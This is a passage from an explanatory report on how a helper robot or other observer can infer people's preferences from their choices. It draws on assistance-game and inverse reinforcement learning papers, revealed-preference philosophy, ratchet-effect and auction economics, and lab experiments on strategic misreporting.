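| Lena | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Omar makes curry every day and Lena makes pie, so the robot never sees either of them make lasagne.

The robot might be wrong to guess that a dish nobody cooked is a good compromise. If Omar valued curry at 0.9 and lasagne at 0.1, and Lena valued pie at 0.9 and lasagne at 0.1, Omar would still cook curry and Lena would still cook pie. Lasagne would be worth 0.2 in total, while curry and pie would be worth 0.9 each.

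Watching people's choices for longer doesn't help. In their July 2020 version, Fickinger and colleagues consider a robot that lets people choose for a while and then makes the same dish every day from then on. Its *regret* is the reward lost over the whole period by not making the best dish every day. With one person who always picks her favourite, the regret is zero, because her first choice shows the robot what to make. According to Theorem 6, when there are several people, some tastes make the regret grow at least in proportion to the number of days, even if nobody makes a mistake.

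The two versions of Omar and Lena show why. If the robot settles on curry or pie, it loses 0.2 a day with the first version, or 73 over a year. If it settles on lasagne, it loses 0.7 a day with the second. It can't tell which version it is serving, and choosing at random would only spread the loss across both cases.

### Getting people to work down their lists

The remedy in both 2020 papers is to reward a person for each choice only once, so that she works down her list.

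In the December version, there are K dishes and K rounds, and everyone picks a dish in each round. If a person hasn't picked the dish before, she gets to eat it, and the dish earns 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. If she has picked it before, she gets nothing and the dish earns no points. After each round, the robot stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/K) and chooses a dinner completely at random. If it never stops this way, it draws the dinner with each dish's chance proportional to its points.

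With three dishes, the probability of stopping after any given round is about 21%.

| Round | Omar picks | Lena picks | Points for each pick | Chance that the robot stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curry | Pie | 1 | 20.6% |
| 2 | Lasagne | Lasagne | 1/2 | 16.4% |
| 3 | Pie | Curry | 1/3 | 13.0% |

Under the formula, the chances of stopping add up to 50% for any number of dishes, so the robot picks at random half the time and uses the points the other half. Curry and pie have 4/3 points each and lasagne has 1, so when the robot uses the points, it chooses lasagne 27% of the time. Overall, the pair can expect a dinner worth 0.66 in total, slightly more than the 0.6 they would get from either favourite but well below the 0.8 they would get from lasagne.

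In this case, choosing by points does slightly worse than picking at random, because lasagne is nobody's first choice. The robot can now infer that both cooks rank lasagne second, but not whether they like it almost as much as their favourites or hardly at all, because the other version of Omar and Lena would have produced the same table.

Fickinger and colleagues measure the scheme by its *distortion*. This is the total reward from the best dish divided by the average total reward from the robot's choice, for the set of tastes that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 would mean the robot always chose the best dish. They state that their scheme's distortion is O(√(K log K)), meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of √(K log K) as the number of dishes, K, increases.

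They say that the bound uses results from voting theory, but the December paper prints no proof. A short argument gives the bound if everyone's picks follow their true ranking and each person's values add up to 1, as the July version assumes:

- A person's second choice can be worth at most 1/2 to her, her third at most 1/3, and so on. A dish's points are therefore never less than its total value.
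- Let W be the total value of the best dish, N the number of people, and H the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. All the points together come to N × H, so the lottery picks the best dish with a probability of at least W/(N × H), and its average value is at least W²/(N × H).
- A random pick is worth N/K on average.
- Each method operates half the time, and the average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product. The scheme's average value is therefore at least W/√(K × H).

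The distortion is at most √(K × H), no matter how many people there are. A purely random pick has a distortion of K, because everyone might care about only one dish.

| Dishes | Distortion of a random pick | Upper limit for the ranking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 87 |

The scheme's advantage over a random pick grows with the number of dishes, but with 100 dishes it could still achieve as little as a twenty-third of the best total. The July version gives the probability of a random pick as 2^(−1/K), while the December version gives it as 1 − 2^(−1/K). With the July formula, if the robot could pick at random after each of three rounds, it would use the points less than 1% of the time, so the December formula is probably a correction.

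All this depends on people revealing their true rankings. The July paper's main text claims that the scheme gives them an incentive to do so. The December paper says its bound relies on people caring less about later rewards than earlier ones, which would lead them to pick their favorite dishes first. Neither text sets out the argument that people would choose honestly.

The December algorithm leaves one gap in what the robot learns, because it lets people repeat a dish. Omar gets nothing from eating pie, so he loses nothing at lunch by picking curry again in the third round. Pie then has 1 point instead of 4/3, which raises the average value of the lottery to him from 0.33 to 0.36. No β would prevent this. The robot can still work out that pie is his last choice, but with ten dishes and a low β he might leave out several that he likes only a little, and the robot wouldn't learn how he ranks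 them.

The robot could close the gap by refusing repeats. Omar would then have exactly 1, 1/2 and 1/3 of a point to hand out, and he would do best to give the most to the dish he likes most. The lottery would be equivalent to drawing one of the two cooks' names at random, then choosing that cook's first, second or third dish with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. In Gibbard's terms this is a mixture of unilateral mechanisms, so honesty would be best even at β = 0, provided that nobody's picks depended on what others had picked. People could therefore write their rankings on a form instead of showing them through what they eat. So some of the straightforward rules that Fickinger and colleagues dismissed as unacceptable do nearly as well, in the worst case, as the scheme they proposed.

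The assumption that everyone's values add up to 1 also gives a person who hardly cares what is for dinner the same total stake as a person who cares a great deal. Choices can't reveal this difference, because the two people might rank the options identically and even make the same choice in every situation. The robot's designer therefore has to decide how to compare them.

### Many reward functions for the same behaviour

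Even if the robot could see what a person would do in every situation that might arise in her kitchen, it couldn't work out her reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early paper on the technique, describes the set of all reward functions under which a given pattern of behaviour is best. Martin points out in a university lecture on the paper that this set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since any behaviour is equally good for a person who doesn't care what happens.

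Fickinger and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that everyone has at least one option worse than their best. But doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change what she should do either, and other alternatives are harder to spot. Suppose a person's oven burns one pie in five, however she bakes it. Two reward functions could describe her:

| | Good pie | Burnt pie | Average in her oven | Average in an oven that burns one pie in twenty |
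|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5 | 0 | 10 | 11.9 |
| Second | 11.25 | 5 | 10 | 10.9 |

If lasagne never burns and is worth 11 to her, she makes lasagne in her own kitchen under either function, and nothing else she does there can show which function is right. But when the robot cooks for her in the better oven, it should make pie if the first function is right and lasagne if the second is.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. They note that many reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well, so they ask which differences affect what the robot will do. Some differences are harmless. Suppose one reward function gives a person 6 for making pastry and takes the 6 back when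 she uses the pastry or throws it away. Her total is the same as if the pastry itself were worth nothing, so the robot can use either function, even in a different oven. The difference between the two functions in the table is harmless only while the oven stays the same.

A robot needs a way to choose among the functions that fit. Martin describes one approach, which favours the function with the largest gap between the best action and the second best. If someone likes their two favourite dishes almost equally, this could greatly exaggerate the difference. The true gap determines how large the person's own-work weight, β, has to be, so a designer can't use the robot's estimate of the gap to check whether β was high enough.

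People's inconsistency can reveal something about how strong their preferences are. In one part of the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues assume that a person picks each dish with a probability proportional to exp(s × its value), where s measures how reliably she picks better dishes. (They write s as β, but this report uses β for something else.) If s is 5, Omar picks curry 70.5% of the time, lasagne 26% and pie 3.5%. The other version of Omar, who values curry at 0.9 and lasagne at 0.1, picks curry 97% of the time and lasagne less than 2%. Over many lunches the robot could tell the two Omars apart, which it couldn't do if they always chose their favourite.

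But the robot would need to know s. Someone who is twice as reliable and whose values are half as far apart would pick each of the three dishes as often as Omar does. A person who almost always cooks curry may love it, or may like it only slightly more than the other dishes but choose carefully. This adds to the problem with the block-building robot, which couldn't tell apart two goals with the same best moves.

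### What the person thought she was choosing

So far the person has known exactly what each option would give her. If she doesn't, her choice can mislead an observer even when nobody is trying to influence anyone. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what she eats next. To interpret her choice correctly, the observer also needs to know what she thought she was eating.

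This is why Hausman objected to inferring preferences from choices alone. He thought economists were right to want testable theories, but that defenders of revealed preference wrongly took this as a reason to avoid mentioning mental states. Even in a non-strategic situation, different combinations of preference and belief can lead to the same choice. Someone may cook lasagne because she likes it best, or because she wrongly thinks the pastry for a dish she likes more has gone off.

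An observer who knew either a person's preferences or her beliefs could infer the other from her choices. For an observer who knows neither, Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, suggest starting with a modest assumption about preferences, such as that people would rather win a dollar than not. The observer can then infer what a person believes from her bets.

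In their example, an experimenter asks someone to name the highest price q, between 0 and 1, at which she would bet that a coin will land tails. The experimenter then draws a price r at random. If r is below q, she gets a bet on tails, which pays $1 with probability 1 − r if the coin lands tails. Otherwise, she gets a bet on heads, which pays $1 with probability r if the coin lands heads. If she thinks the probability of tails is p, the bet on tails gives her a p(1 − r) chance of winning and the bet on heads gives her a (1 − p)r chance. Tails is the better bet exactly when r is below p, so she does best to name q = p.

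Suppose she names 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. Since the coin is fair, she has revealed a mistake. Köszegi and Rabin think the natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is "due". Her choices would also fit a rational person who just enjoys betting on a change, but they call such preferences "wacky".

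An observer who knows about the mistake can learn more from her other choices. After six heads, she would rather have blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round. If she gives tails a probability of 0.55, this arrangement gives her blueberries in the case she thinks is more likely, so she must prefer blueberries. An observer who assumed she knew the coin was fair couldn't infer this, because the two arrangements would look equally good.

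People can also be wrong about themselves. In another of Köszegi and Rabin's examples, someone bets on what she will order later. If she is hungry now, she bets on a full main course, and if she is full, she bets on a starter. But her order will depend only on how hungry she is when she makes it. A robot that took her dinner order just after lunch would get an honest answer but might well make too little food. To correct for this, the robot would need to know how hungry she was when she ordered and how much hunger affects her predictions.

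The method also needs some circumstances in which people don't make mistakes, as a baseline for measuring mistakes elsewhere. Choosing those circumstances requires evidence about how people think. An incentive to be honest doesn't guarantee that people will see what is best for them, as applicants' mistakes in matching programmes show.

### Doing something and having it done

When the robot infers from Ida's lunch what she would like for dinner, it assumes that she values a dish the same no matter who makes it. Fickinger and colleagues make this assumption in their model by using one reward function for both the person's work and the robot's. In practice, what a person chooses to do also depends on how much effort it takes and how good she is at it.

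Suppose pie is still worth 10 to Ida and lasagne 7, but making pastry is so tedious that it takes 4 off the value of the pie at lunch. The robot makes for dinner whatever she made for lunch, and a pie it makes is worth the full 10 because she doesn't have to make the pastry. If she makes pie, she gets 6β + 10, and if she makes lasagne, she gets 7β + 7. She therefore makes pie only if β is below 3. If β is above 3, she makes lasagne at lunch and gets lasagne at dinner, although a pie from the robot would have been worth 3 more to her.

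Here a higher β gives the robot worse information about what it should do. Ida's choice of lunch accurately reflects what she prefers to make, and the more that matters to her, the less it reflects what she would like someone else to make. Limited skill has the same effect. If Ida enjoyed making pastry but burnt 40% of her pies, and a burnt pie was worth nothing, pie would again be worth 6 to her at lunch. To infer from her choice of lasagne that she would prefer pie from the robot, the robot would need to know how much effort each dish takes her and how often it goes wrong.

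People may also follow a norm instead of acting on their preferences. The economist Amartya Sen argued this in 1973 using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners can shorten his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both confess than if neither does. If both follow a rule against informing on a friend, neither confesses, and both end up better off, by their own preferences, than if they had acted on them. An observer who inferred their preferences from their silence would wrongly conclude that each would rather stay silent than confess.

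Washing up can have the same structure. Say Ida and Ruth each have a pile of pans, and washing a pile costs the washer 3 but is worth 2 to each of them. Ida's reward is then:

| | Ruth washes hers | Ruth leaves hers |
|---|---|---|
| Ida washes hers | 1 | −1 |
| Ida leaves hers | 2 | 0 |

Ida does better by leaving her pans unwashed, whatever Ruth does, and the same is true for Ruth. If they both follow a rule that everyone washes their own pans, each gets 1 instead of 0. A robot might infer that Ida likes washing up and leave the pans for her, when she would be delighted for it to wash them. Raising β wouldn't correct this if she follows the rule without weighing what she gains. The robot needs to know that she is following a rule, and whether the rule is about the pans being clean or about who cleans them.

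One could say that Ida does prefer to wash her pans, all things considered, because she cares about keeping to the rule. Her choice would then match her preferences, but the robot still wouldn't know whether to take over the washing up.

Köszegi and Rabin use a deliberately absurd example to show that no amount of choice data can settle this kind of question. A person might always choose cake over a painful death when she has the choice, but be happier if someone imposed death on her than if someone imposed cake. Her choices can't rule this out, because they only show what she prefers when she has a choice. Asking her which she would like imposed doesn't help, because that also gives her a choice.

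Nobody believes that anyone has such preferences, but to rule them out we have to assume something that her behaviour doesn't show. That assumption is safe when the choice is between cake and death, but less safe when a guest politely declines a second helping that she would be pleased to find on her plate.

### The case for relying on choices

Some philosophers think that these objections do little damage to revealed preference. Beck distinguishes a research programme, which looks for utility functions that fit people's choices, from two claims. One is that economists should consider only choices as evidence. The other is that in economics a "preference" just means a pattern in what someone does or would choose. The recent dispute is mostly about this last claim.

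Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that an economist has to consider what people believe. She argues that beliefs belong in the description of the options, so a preference can still be a pattern of choice. On this view, an economist should record that Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado cream, and her choice reveals something true about how she ranks that option. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism" and argues that it leaves the usual methods and motives of revealed preference intact.

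She also sees three advantages in not treating preferences as mental states, according to Beck. Economists can keep their subject separate from psychology, they don't have to rely on doubtful theories of how people decide, and the same theory can cover choosers who decide in very different ways.

Another of her arguments, which Beck also discusses, concerns someone who drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. To give her a consistent ranking, an economist has to distinguish "coffee on a day with an important meeting" from "coffee on an ordinary day". But she probably never makes that distinction herself. On the ordinary morning she just wants coffee and doesn't think about staying calm. The preferences that best fit her choices therefore may not match anything in her mind.

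In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends that economists first describe the options in whatever detail is needed to capture the pattern of choices, and then ask which mental states explain the pattern. She expects most explanations to involve particular features of the options, such as the taste of coffee, rather than an overall ranking. Economists who assume from the start that people have such a ranking in their heads could miss this.

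Beck disagrees. He argues that a functionalist, who defines a mental state by its causes and effects regardless of the brain mechanism responsible, can have all three advantages of the black box too. Identifying preferences with choices removes one step of inference, but Beck thinks this helps little if an observer still needs to know someone's beliefs to predict what she will do next. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, go further and compare preferences to electrons, which scientists can't observe directly but treat as real.

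Critics also argue that a preference can't explain a choice if the two are the same thing. If "Sam prefers falafel" only means that she chooses falafel, her preference can't cause that choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on a theory of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She favours a unificationist view, on which a good explanation brings many facts under a few patterns. On this view, a single ranking that fits hundreds of purchases can explain them even if it causes none of them.

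Describing options in enough detail can make any behaviour look consistent. The shopper who bought curry on Monday, lasagne on Tuesday and pie on Wednesday failed GARP. If Monday's curry and Wednesday's curry are different options, her choices no longer imply circular preferences, but we also can't use them to predict what she will buy on Thursday. Thoma's advice to look for patterns within a particular context limits this problem, since a pattern has to recur before anyone can find it.

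Thoma's approach is reasonable for an economist who wants to predict what people will buy, and it doesn't require anyone to settle what a preference is. The robot has a harder job because Ida has chosen only between dishes she makes herself, and "a pie that Ida makes" and "a pie that the robot makes for her" are different options when described in enough detail. To decide what to cook, the robot needs to know whether she made lasagne for the taste or to avoid making pastry. Thoma leaves that question about mental states until after the pattern is clear, but the robot has to answer it before it starts cooking.

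## Economic models in which today's choice sets tomorrow's terms

The robot in the kitchen is trying to please the people it watches, but economists have more often studied observers with interests of their own. A seller who learns that a customer would pay more can charge more, and a planner who learns that a factory could produce more can raise its quota. People then have a reason to hide what they want or can do, but they usually have to give up something today to do so.

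### Refusing a good price

Suppose a pie is worth 1 to Ida, and a baker offers her one today for 0.60. If she buys it, he will ask 0.95 tomorrow. If she refuses, he will ask 0.30. Let δ be the weight she puts on tomorrow relative to today. Buying today and tomorrow gives her

(1 − 0.60) + δ(1 − 0.95) = 0.40 + 0.05δ,

and waiting for the cheaper pie gives her 0.70δ. Waiting is better if δ is above 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62. She then turns down a pie that she would gladly have bought from a baker with no memory, and he wrongly concludes that it is worth less than 0.60 to her.

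With tomorrow's weight set to 1, β equals 1/δ. Ida buys honestly only if β exceeds 0.65/0.40, or 1.625, so her own-work share must be above 62%. (The match with 0.62 is a coincidence.) This is the same condition as in the kitchen. If she expected to buy ten more pies at the later price, refusing would gain her 6.5 instead of 0.65, and β would have to be above 16.

The proof for the kitchen had to allow for a robot that made curry because Ida had cooked pie, although building such a robot seemed perverse. The baker's rule also gives Ida a worse deal because she showed that she likes pie, but this is ordinary business for him. Worst-case thresholds therefore matter more when the observer gains at the person's expense.

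The baker might not keep these prices, though. If every customer who loves pie refuses the first one, a refusal no longer shows that a customer cares little for pie, so the baker has less reason to drop the price to 0.30. We therefore have to work out the customers' choices and the baker's response together.

### A quota that rises with output

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a central planner and a factory. The factory knows how productive it is, but the planner sees only its output. The planner revises the terms after the first year and can't commit in advance to any particular revision. A factory that expects tougher terms after a good year holds back output, which economists call the *ratchet effect*.

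Suppose the planner pays $1 for each unit above a quota of 10. Making y units costs an ordinary factory y²/40 dollars and a productive one y²/80. An ordinary factory does best to make 20 units, which leaves it with no profit. A productive factory can make its own best output of 40 or pose as ordinary by making 20:

| Productive factory's output | Payment | Cost | Profit this year | Quota next year | Profit next year |
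|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $30 | $20 | $10 | 20 | $0 |
| 20 | $10 | $5 | $5 | 10 | $10 |

If the factory poses as ordinary, it loses $5 this year and gains $10 next year, so it is honest only if δ is below 1/2, which means β is above 2.

The last column assumes that the planner takes any factory making 20 units to be ordinary. If most productive factories posed as ordinary by making 20, he would realise this and offer a lower bonus, so they would gain less by posing. Freixas and colleagues show that there are three possible outcomes. Productive factories reveal themselves if posing costs at least as much as they could gain from it when the planner is fully deceived. They all pose if it costs no more than they gain from it when the planner knows that they all do it. If the cost is between those two amounts, they pose some of the time, so a factory that makes 40 must be productive, but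 one that makes 20 could be either kind.

The planner can also pay for honesty. With a bonus of $1.20 a unit, posing as ordinary would cost the productive factory $7.20, so it would be honest for any δ below 0.72. But if a unit is worth only $1 to the planner, he is paying for units that cost more to make than they are worth. A harsher method is to set first-year terms on which an ordinary factory would rather not operate. A productive factory could then pose as ordinary only by making nothing. Freixas and colleagues find cases in which this is the planner's best policy, even though he would keep both kinds of factory open if there were only one year.

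The planner would do at least as well if he could commit to his second-year terms in advance. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) shows that, in a similar model, his best commitment is to offer the same contract in both years and ignore what he learns. The factory's choice then has no effect on its future, so the factory is honest at any positive β. Freixas and colleagues give several reasons why planners don't make such commitments, including that a successor may not feel bound by them and that a plan covering every contingency is expensive to write.

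If a robot promised to ignore what people chose for lunch, they would also choose honestly, but the robot would be no better at choosing dinner. Fickinger and colleagues want the robot to use what it learns from lunch, so they need a high β. With a high β, the robot doesn't have to promise anything, and people don't have to know its rule or trust it to follow one.

### When a smaller lie is always available

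Laffont and Tirole also prove a result that looks like the opposite of the one by Fickinger and colleagues. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two years. Only the firm knows its basic cost, which can be any number in a range, and the firm can lower the final cost through effort that the regulator can't see. They show that if the regulator can't commit to the second year's terms, no first-year contract makes every firm reveal its basic cost, however little the firm cares about the second year.

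A small departure from the best choice costs very little. Suppose that a firm that exaggerates its basic cost by x million dollars loses x²/2 million this year, but gains x million next year because the regulator overestimates what the project must cost it. Even if β is 100, so that δ is 0.01, a firm that exaggerates by $10,000 loses $50 and gains the equivalent of $100. If β is 1,000, it could still gain by exaggerating by $1,000.

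The regulator might try to prevent this by paying noticeably more for each small reduction in the final cost. But the extra pay would tempt slightly less efficient firms to pose as more efficient ones, collect the money in the first year, and turn down the tougher contract in the second. Laffont and Tirole prove that no payment schedule can remove both temptations.

This is consistent with the threshold of M/γ, which is infinite here because the smallest gap, γ, is zero. But near-ties distort more choices here than in the housemates' vote, where at high β only the few people who were almost indifferent between two dishes had a reason to lie. When output can vary continuously, every firm has an option almost as good as its best one, and the regulator's response makes nearly all of them want to choose it.

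A higher β still lets the regulator distinguish firms more finely. If the cost of effort rises with its square, he can sort firms into bands, each with its own cost target. Laffont and Tirole prove that in any such arrangement the targets must be at least δ times the efficient saving apart, where the efficient saving is the amount by which a firm should reduce its cost if the effort is to be worth its cost. If the efficient saving is $1 million and both years count equally, the targets must be at least $1 million apart. With a β of 10, they can be as little as $100,000 apart. A firm's choice reveals its band but not its place within it. If the regulator's initial uncertainty is small, his best simple policy is to give every firm the same target, and he learns nothing from the firms' choices.

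### What a seller can learn from an impatient buyer

Unlike planners, who may be unable to bind themselves, a website can commit to a pricing rule by publishing its algorithm. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies sellers of online advertising space, who often face the same lone bidder thousands of times. The seller announces how each price will depend on the buyer's past decisions, and the buyer then chooses whatever gains her the most over all the rounds.

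Standard learning algorithms do badly here because they converge on the price that earns the most given how the buyer behaves. A buyer who rejects everything above a few cents soon gets offers of a few cents. By the usual measure this counts as success, because no other fixed price would have earned more from the same decisions. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what he would have earned from an honest buyer, who accepts any price up to her true value.

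One of their algorithms starts at a price of 1 and cuts it by a fixed percentage after each refusal. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, the space is worth 1 to the buyer in each, and every refusal lowers the price by about 1%, as their formula recommends for that many rounds. An honest buyer would pay 10,000 in total. The results for a strategic buyer depend on how much less she values each round than the one before:

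| Buyer | Refusals before she starts buying | Price she then pays | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each round counts 10% less than the last | 9 | 0.91 | about 9,100 |
| All rounds count equally | 459 | 0.01 | about 100 |

The seller does well against the impatient buyer even though β is only 1/9, because each refusal lowers the later prices by only 1%. At her rate of discounting, all the later rounds together count nine times as much to her as the present one, but once the price has fallen to 0.91 she loses more by refusing than she gains. If the seller halved the price after each refusal instead, the same buyer would refuse three times and then pay 0.125. A low β can be enough if the observer responds slowly, and the seller can respond slowly because he cares about all 10,000 rounds equally.

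No pricing algorithm works well with a perfectly patient buyer. Amin and colleagues add up the weights that the buyer puts on all the rounds and prove that, for any algorithm, some buyer makes the seller lose at least a twelfth of that sum. For the impatient buyer the sum is 10, so this minimum loss is less than 1 however many rounds there are. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the sum equals the number of rounds, so the seller loses at least 1/12 per round on average, no matter how long the selling continues.

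The seller's difficulty is in using what he learns about the buyer's value. If he drew every price at random, he would get honest answers, because no answer could affect a later price. He would soon know her value, but he couldn't use it to set prices. Some algorithms therefore alternate between learning the value and using it. Amin and colleagues describe one that tests a list of prices for a while and then charges whichever earned the most. The buyer has no reason to lie in the second phase. Lengthening the first phase teaches the seller little, but it discourages lying there because the buyer would have to give up more purchases.

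Choices are also less reliable here when the options are nearly tied. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes a first phase with random prices between 0 and 1. A lie costs the buyer the difference between the price and her value, so she loses almost nothing when the two are close. In 1,000 rounds, only about 20 prices will fall within 0.01 of her value, too few for lies in those rounds to change much of what the seller learns. If her value is the same every time, he can estimate it fairly accurately, but never exactly.

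### Exaggeration that an observer can undo

An observer can sometimes work out the truth even when everybody lies. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies someone who wants to seem better than they are but loses something by lying. The loss may come from a possible audit, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying, and each further exaggeration adds more to the loss than the last. This loss corresponds to β, and someone whose claim has no effect on anyone else loses least by being honest.

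In a simplified version, job applicants have skills spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each point in the employer's estimate of an applicant's skill adds 1 to the applicant's payoff, and exaggerating by d points subtracts d²/20. If the employer believed every claim, applicants would exaggerate by 10 points, where the loss from one more point equals the gain. Knowing this, the employer subtracts 10 from each claim. But claiming one more point still raises the estimate by one point, so applicants still exaggerate by 10.

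An applicant with a skill of 50 therefore claims 60, and the employer correctly infers a skill of 50. The lie lowers the applicant's payoff by 5, but honesty would be worse because the employer would take an honest claim of 50 to mean 40. If the employer knew how much lying lowers an applicant's payoff, claims in the middle of the scale would be as informative as honest ones.

This fails at the top of the scale, where applicants run out of higher claims to make. Everyone with a skill above about 84 claims 100, and the employer can tell only that they average 92. (The least skilled applicant doesn't exaggerate, having nobody below to stand out from.) If the penalty for lying were ten times as large, most applicants would exaggerate by only 1 point, and only those above about 98 would claim 100. Kartik proves that on a scale like this one some applicants at the top always make the same claim,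 however large the penalty. Kartik et al. (2007) had already shown that if the scale has no upper limit, the observer can recover everyone's true position even when the penalty is very small.

Applicants in Kartik's model approach honesty but never reach it, while Fickinger and colleagues get exact honesty from a finite β, again because of the size of the smallest lie. Suppose skills and claims came only in levels 25 points apart. The smallest exaggeration would then cost 625/20, or about 31, and could gain only 25 from an employer who took claims at face value. Everyone would be honest, and the employer would be right to believe them. A finite cost produces honesty when even the smallest lie costs more than it can gain. If lies can be as small as people like, people exaggerate, and the observer can correct for this only by knowing how much lying costs. The observer could not make that correction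 if half the applicants refused to lie at all, because a claim of 60 could come from an honest applicant with a skill of 60 or an exaggerating one with a skill of 50.

Kartik points out that doubt about the observer can work like a lying cost. If the observer takes a claim at face value with probability q, this affects the sender in the same way as a lying cost with a weight of q/(1 − q). Similarly, suppose that with probability q the robot serves Ida whatever she cooked, and otherwise follows its usual rule. Even if she got nothing from lunch itself, the chance of eating the same dish again would act as a β of q/(1 − q), so q is her own-work share. If the robot copied her half the time, β would be 1.

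An observer can sometimes get a better result by letting people lie. Economists who design mechanisms usually rely on the *revelation principle*, which holds that if a mechanism can achieve a result when people lie, another can achieve it when they are honest. The second mechanism responds to each person's honest report as the first would have responded to their lie. The principle does not always hold when false reports are costly, and *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) studies when it still does.

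To see how it can fail, suppose a job is worth 10 to every candidate, and an employer wants to hire anyone who is at least skilled. Claims cost the following amounts:

| Candidate | Claiming to be skilled | Claiming to be brilliant |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 5 | 15 |
| Skilled | 0 | 5 |
| Brilliant | 0 | 0 |

If the employer hires everyone who claims to be skilled, unskilled candidates will pay 5 to get a job worth 10. If he hires only those who claim to be brilliant, the skilled candidates will lie and the unskilled ones won't, so he hires exactly the people he wants. He couldn't do this with any rule under which all the candidates are honest, because an unskilled candidate could always copy a skilled one for 5. Fickinger and colleagues look for a β at which everyone is honest under every rule, which is more than an observer needs if he can predict who will lie and how.

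### Safety in numbers

A single person usually has less influence in a larger group. Suppose the baker sets one price for all his customers tomorrow. The price will be 0.30 if none of them buys today, and each purchase raises it by the same amount, up to 0.95 if they all buy. With 1,000 customers, Ida can lower tomorrow's price by only 0.00065 if she refuses to buy, and she would give up 0.40 by refusing. A β of 0.002 is enough to make her honest, compared with 1.625 when she was the only customer.

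The baker might instead charge 0.95 if at least half of his customers buy today and 0.30 if fewer do. When exactly 499 of the other 999 buy, Ida's decision determines the price, and refusing gains her the full 0.65. If she knows this, she needs a β above 1.625 however many other customers there are. If she doesn't, she has to weight the gain by its probability. The table assumes that each other customer is equally likely to buy or refuse.

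| Customers | Chance that Ida decides the price | β needed if she doesn't know | β needed if she knows she is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 0.40 | 1.625 |
| 100 | 8.0% | 0.13 | 1.625 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.041 | 1.625 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.013 | 1.625 |

Her chance of deciding the price is highest when each of the others is equally likely to buy or not. If each were 55% likely to buy, her chance among 1,000 customers would be only 0.015%.

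In *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019), Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish base a standard of honesty on this kind of uncertainty. A rule meets it if the most that anyone can expect to gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the group grows, provided that each person sees the others' reports as independent random draws. This standard is enough if people have only a rough idea of what others have done. Fickinger and colleagues use a stricter one, which protects even against someone who knows exactly what everyone else has done. In their result, honesty has to be best whatever the others do, including the one case in a thousand where a single choice is decisive, which is why N, the number of people, doesn't appear in their threshold.

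If lying doesn't lower people's reward, even a tiny gain is enough reason to lie, which is why the retraining scheme needed its random stage. When lying does lower their reward, a larger group can make up for a low β. Suppose the robot averages everyone's chilli again, and Ida's reward at each meal falls with the square of the distance from her ideal of 4 spoonfuls. If everyone cooked honestly, the average would be 6. If the others are honest and the number of cooks, N, is large, she does best to use about 2/(βN) spoonfuls less than she likes. With 1,000 cooks, that is 0.002 of a spoonful for a β of 1 and 0.2 for a β of 0.01. She never becomes perfectly honest, because a small enough change to her lunch barely lowers her reward, but the robot can infer her tastes almost exactly.

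This depends on the rule giving each person less influence as the group grows. In the example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one labeller among 101 could still overturn the result, because the system let him claim to care a hundred times as much as anyone else. Similarly, in auctions where winners pay what they bid, a lower bid saves a winner money no matter how many other bidders there are.

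Having many people also doesn't help if the observer treats each one separately. If a baker sets each regular's price from that customer's own purchases, each of 10,000 customers would face the same choice Ida did when he sold pies only to her. By contrast, Amin and colleagues note that buyers have no reason to lie when each appears only once and the price depends only on earlier buyers.

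## Laboratory experiments on stakes, observation and honest choice

In the models, the baker's customers and the planner's factory managers know exactly what they would gain by lying, but real people have to work it out, and some may not bother or may dislike deceiving anyone. In a laboratory, experimenters can set what people would lose and could gain by making a false choice, then see whether they lie when the models predict they will.

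### Renting a food stand

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2008), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied the ratchet effect with a game about renting a food stand on a campus. They recruited 159 students in France to play either firms that owned a stand or talented workers who rented one. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up about two-thirds of the workforce.

In the first week the rent was 15. After rent, a talented worker earned 35 if she chose high output and 22.5 if she chose low output. The firm saw her output but not her talent, then set the total rent for the next two weeks at either 30 or 66. With her best output, she would earn 70 over those two weeks at the low rent and 34 at the high rent.

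Hiding her talent therefore made her lose 12.5 and could gain her 36. Her own-work weight, β, was 1/2, because one week of free choice came before two weeks on the firm's terms. If the firm always raised the rent after high output and never after low output, β would have to be above 1.44 for her to choose honestly.

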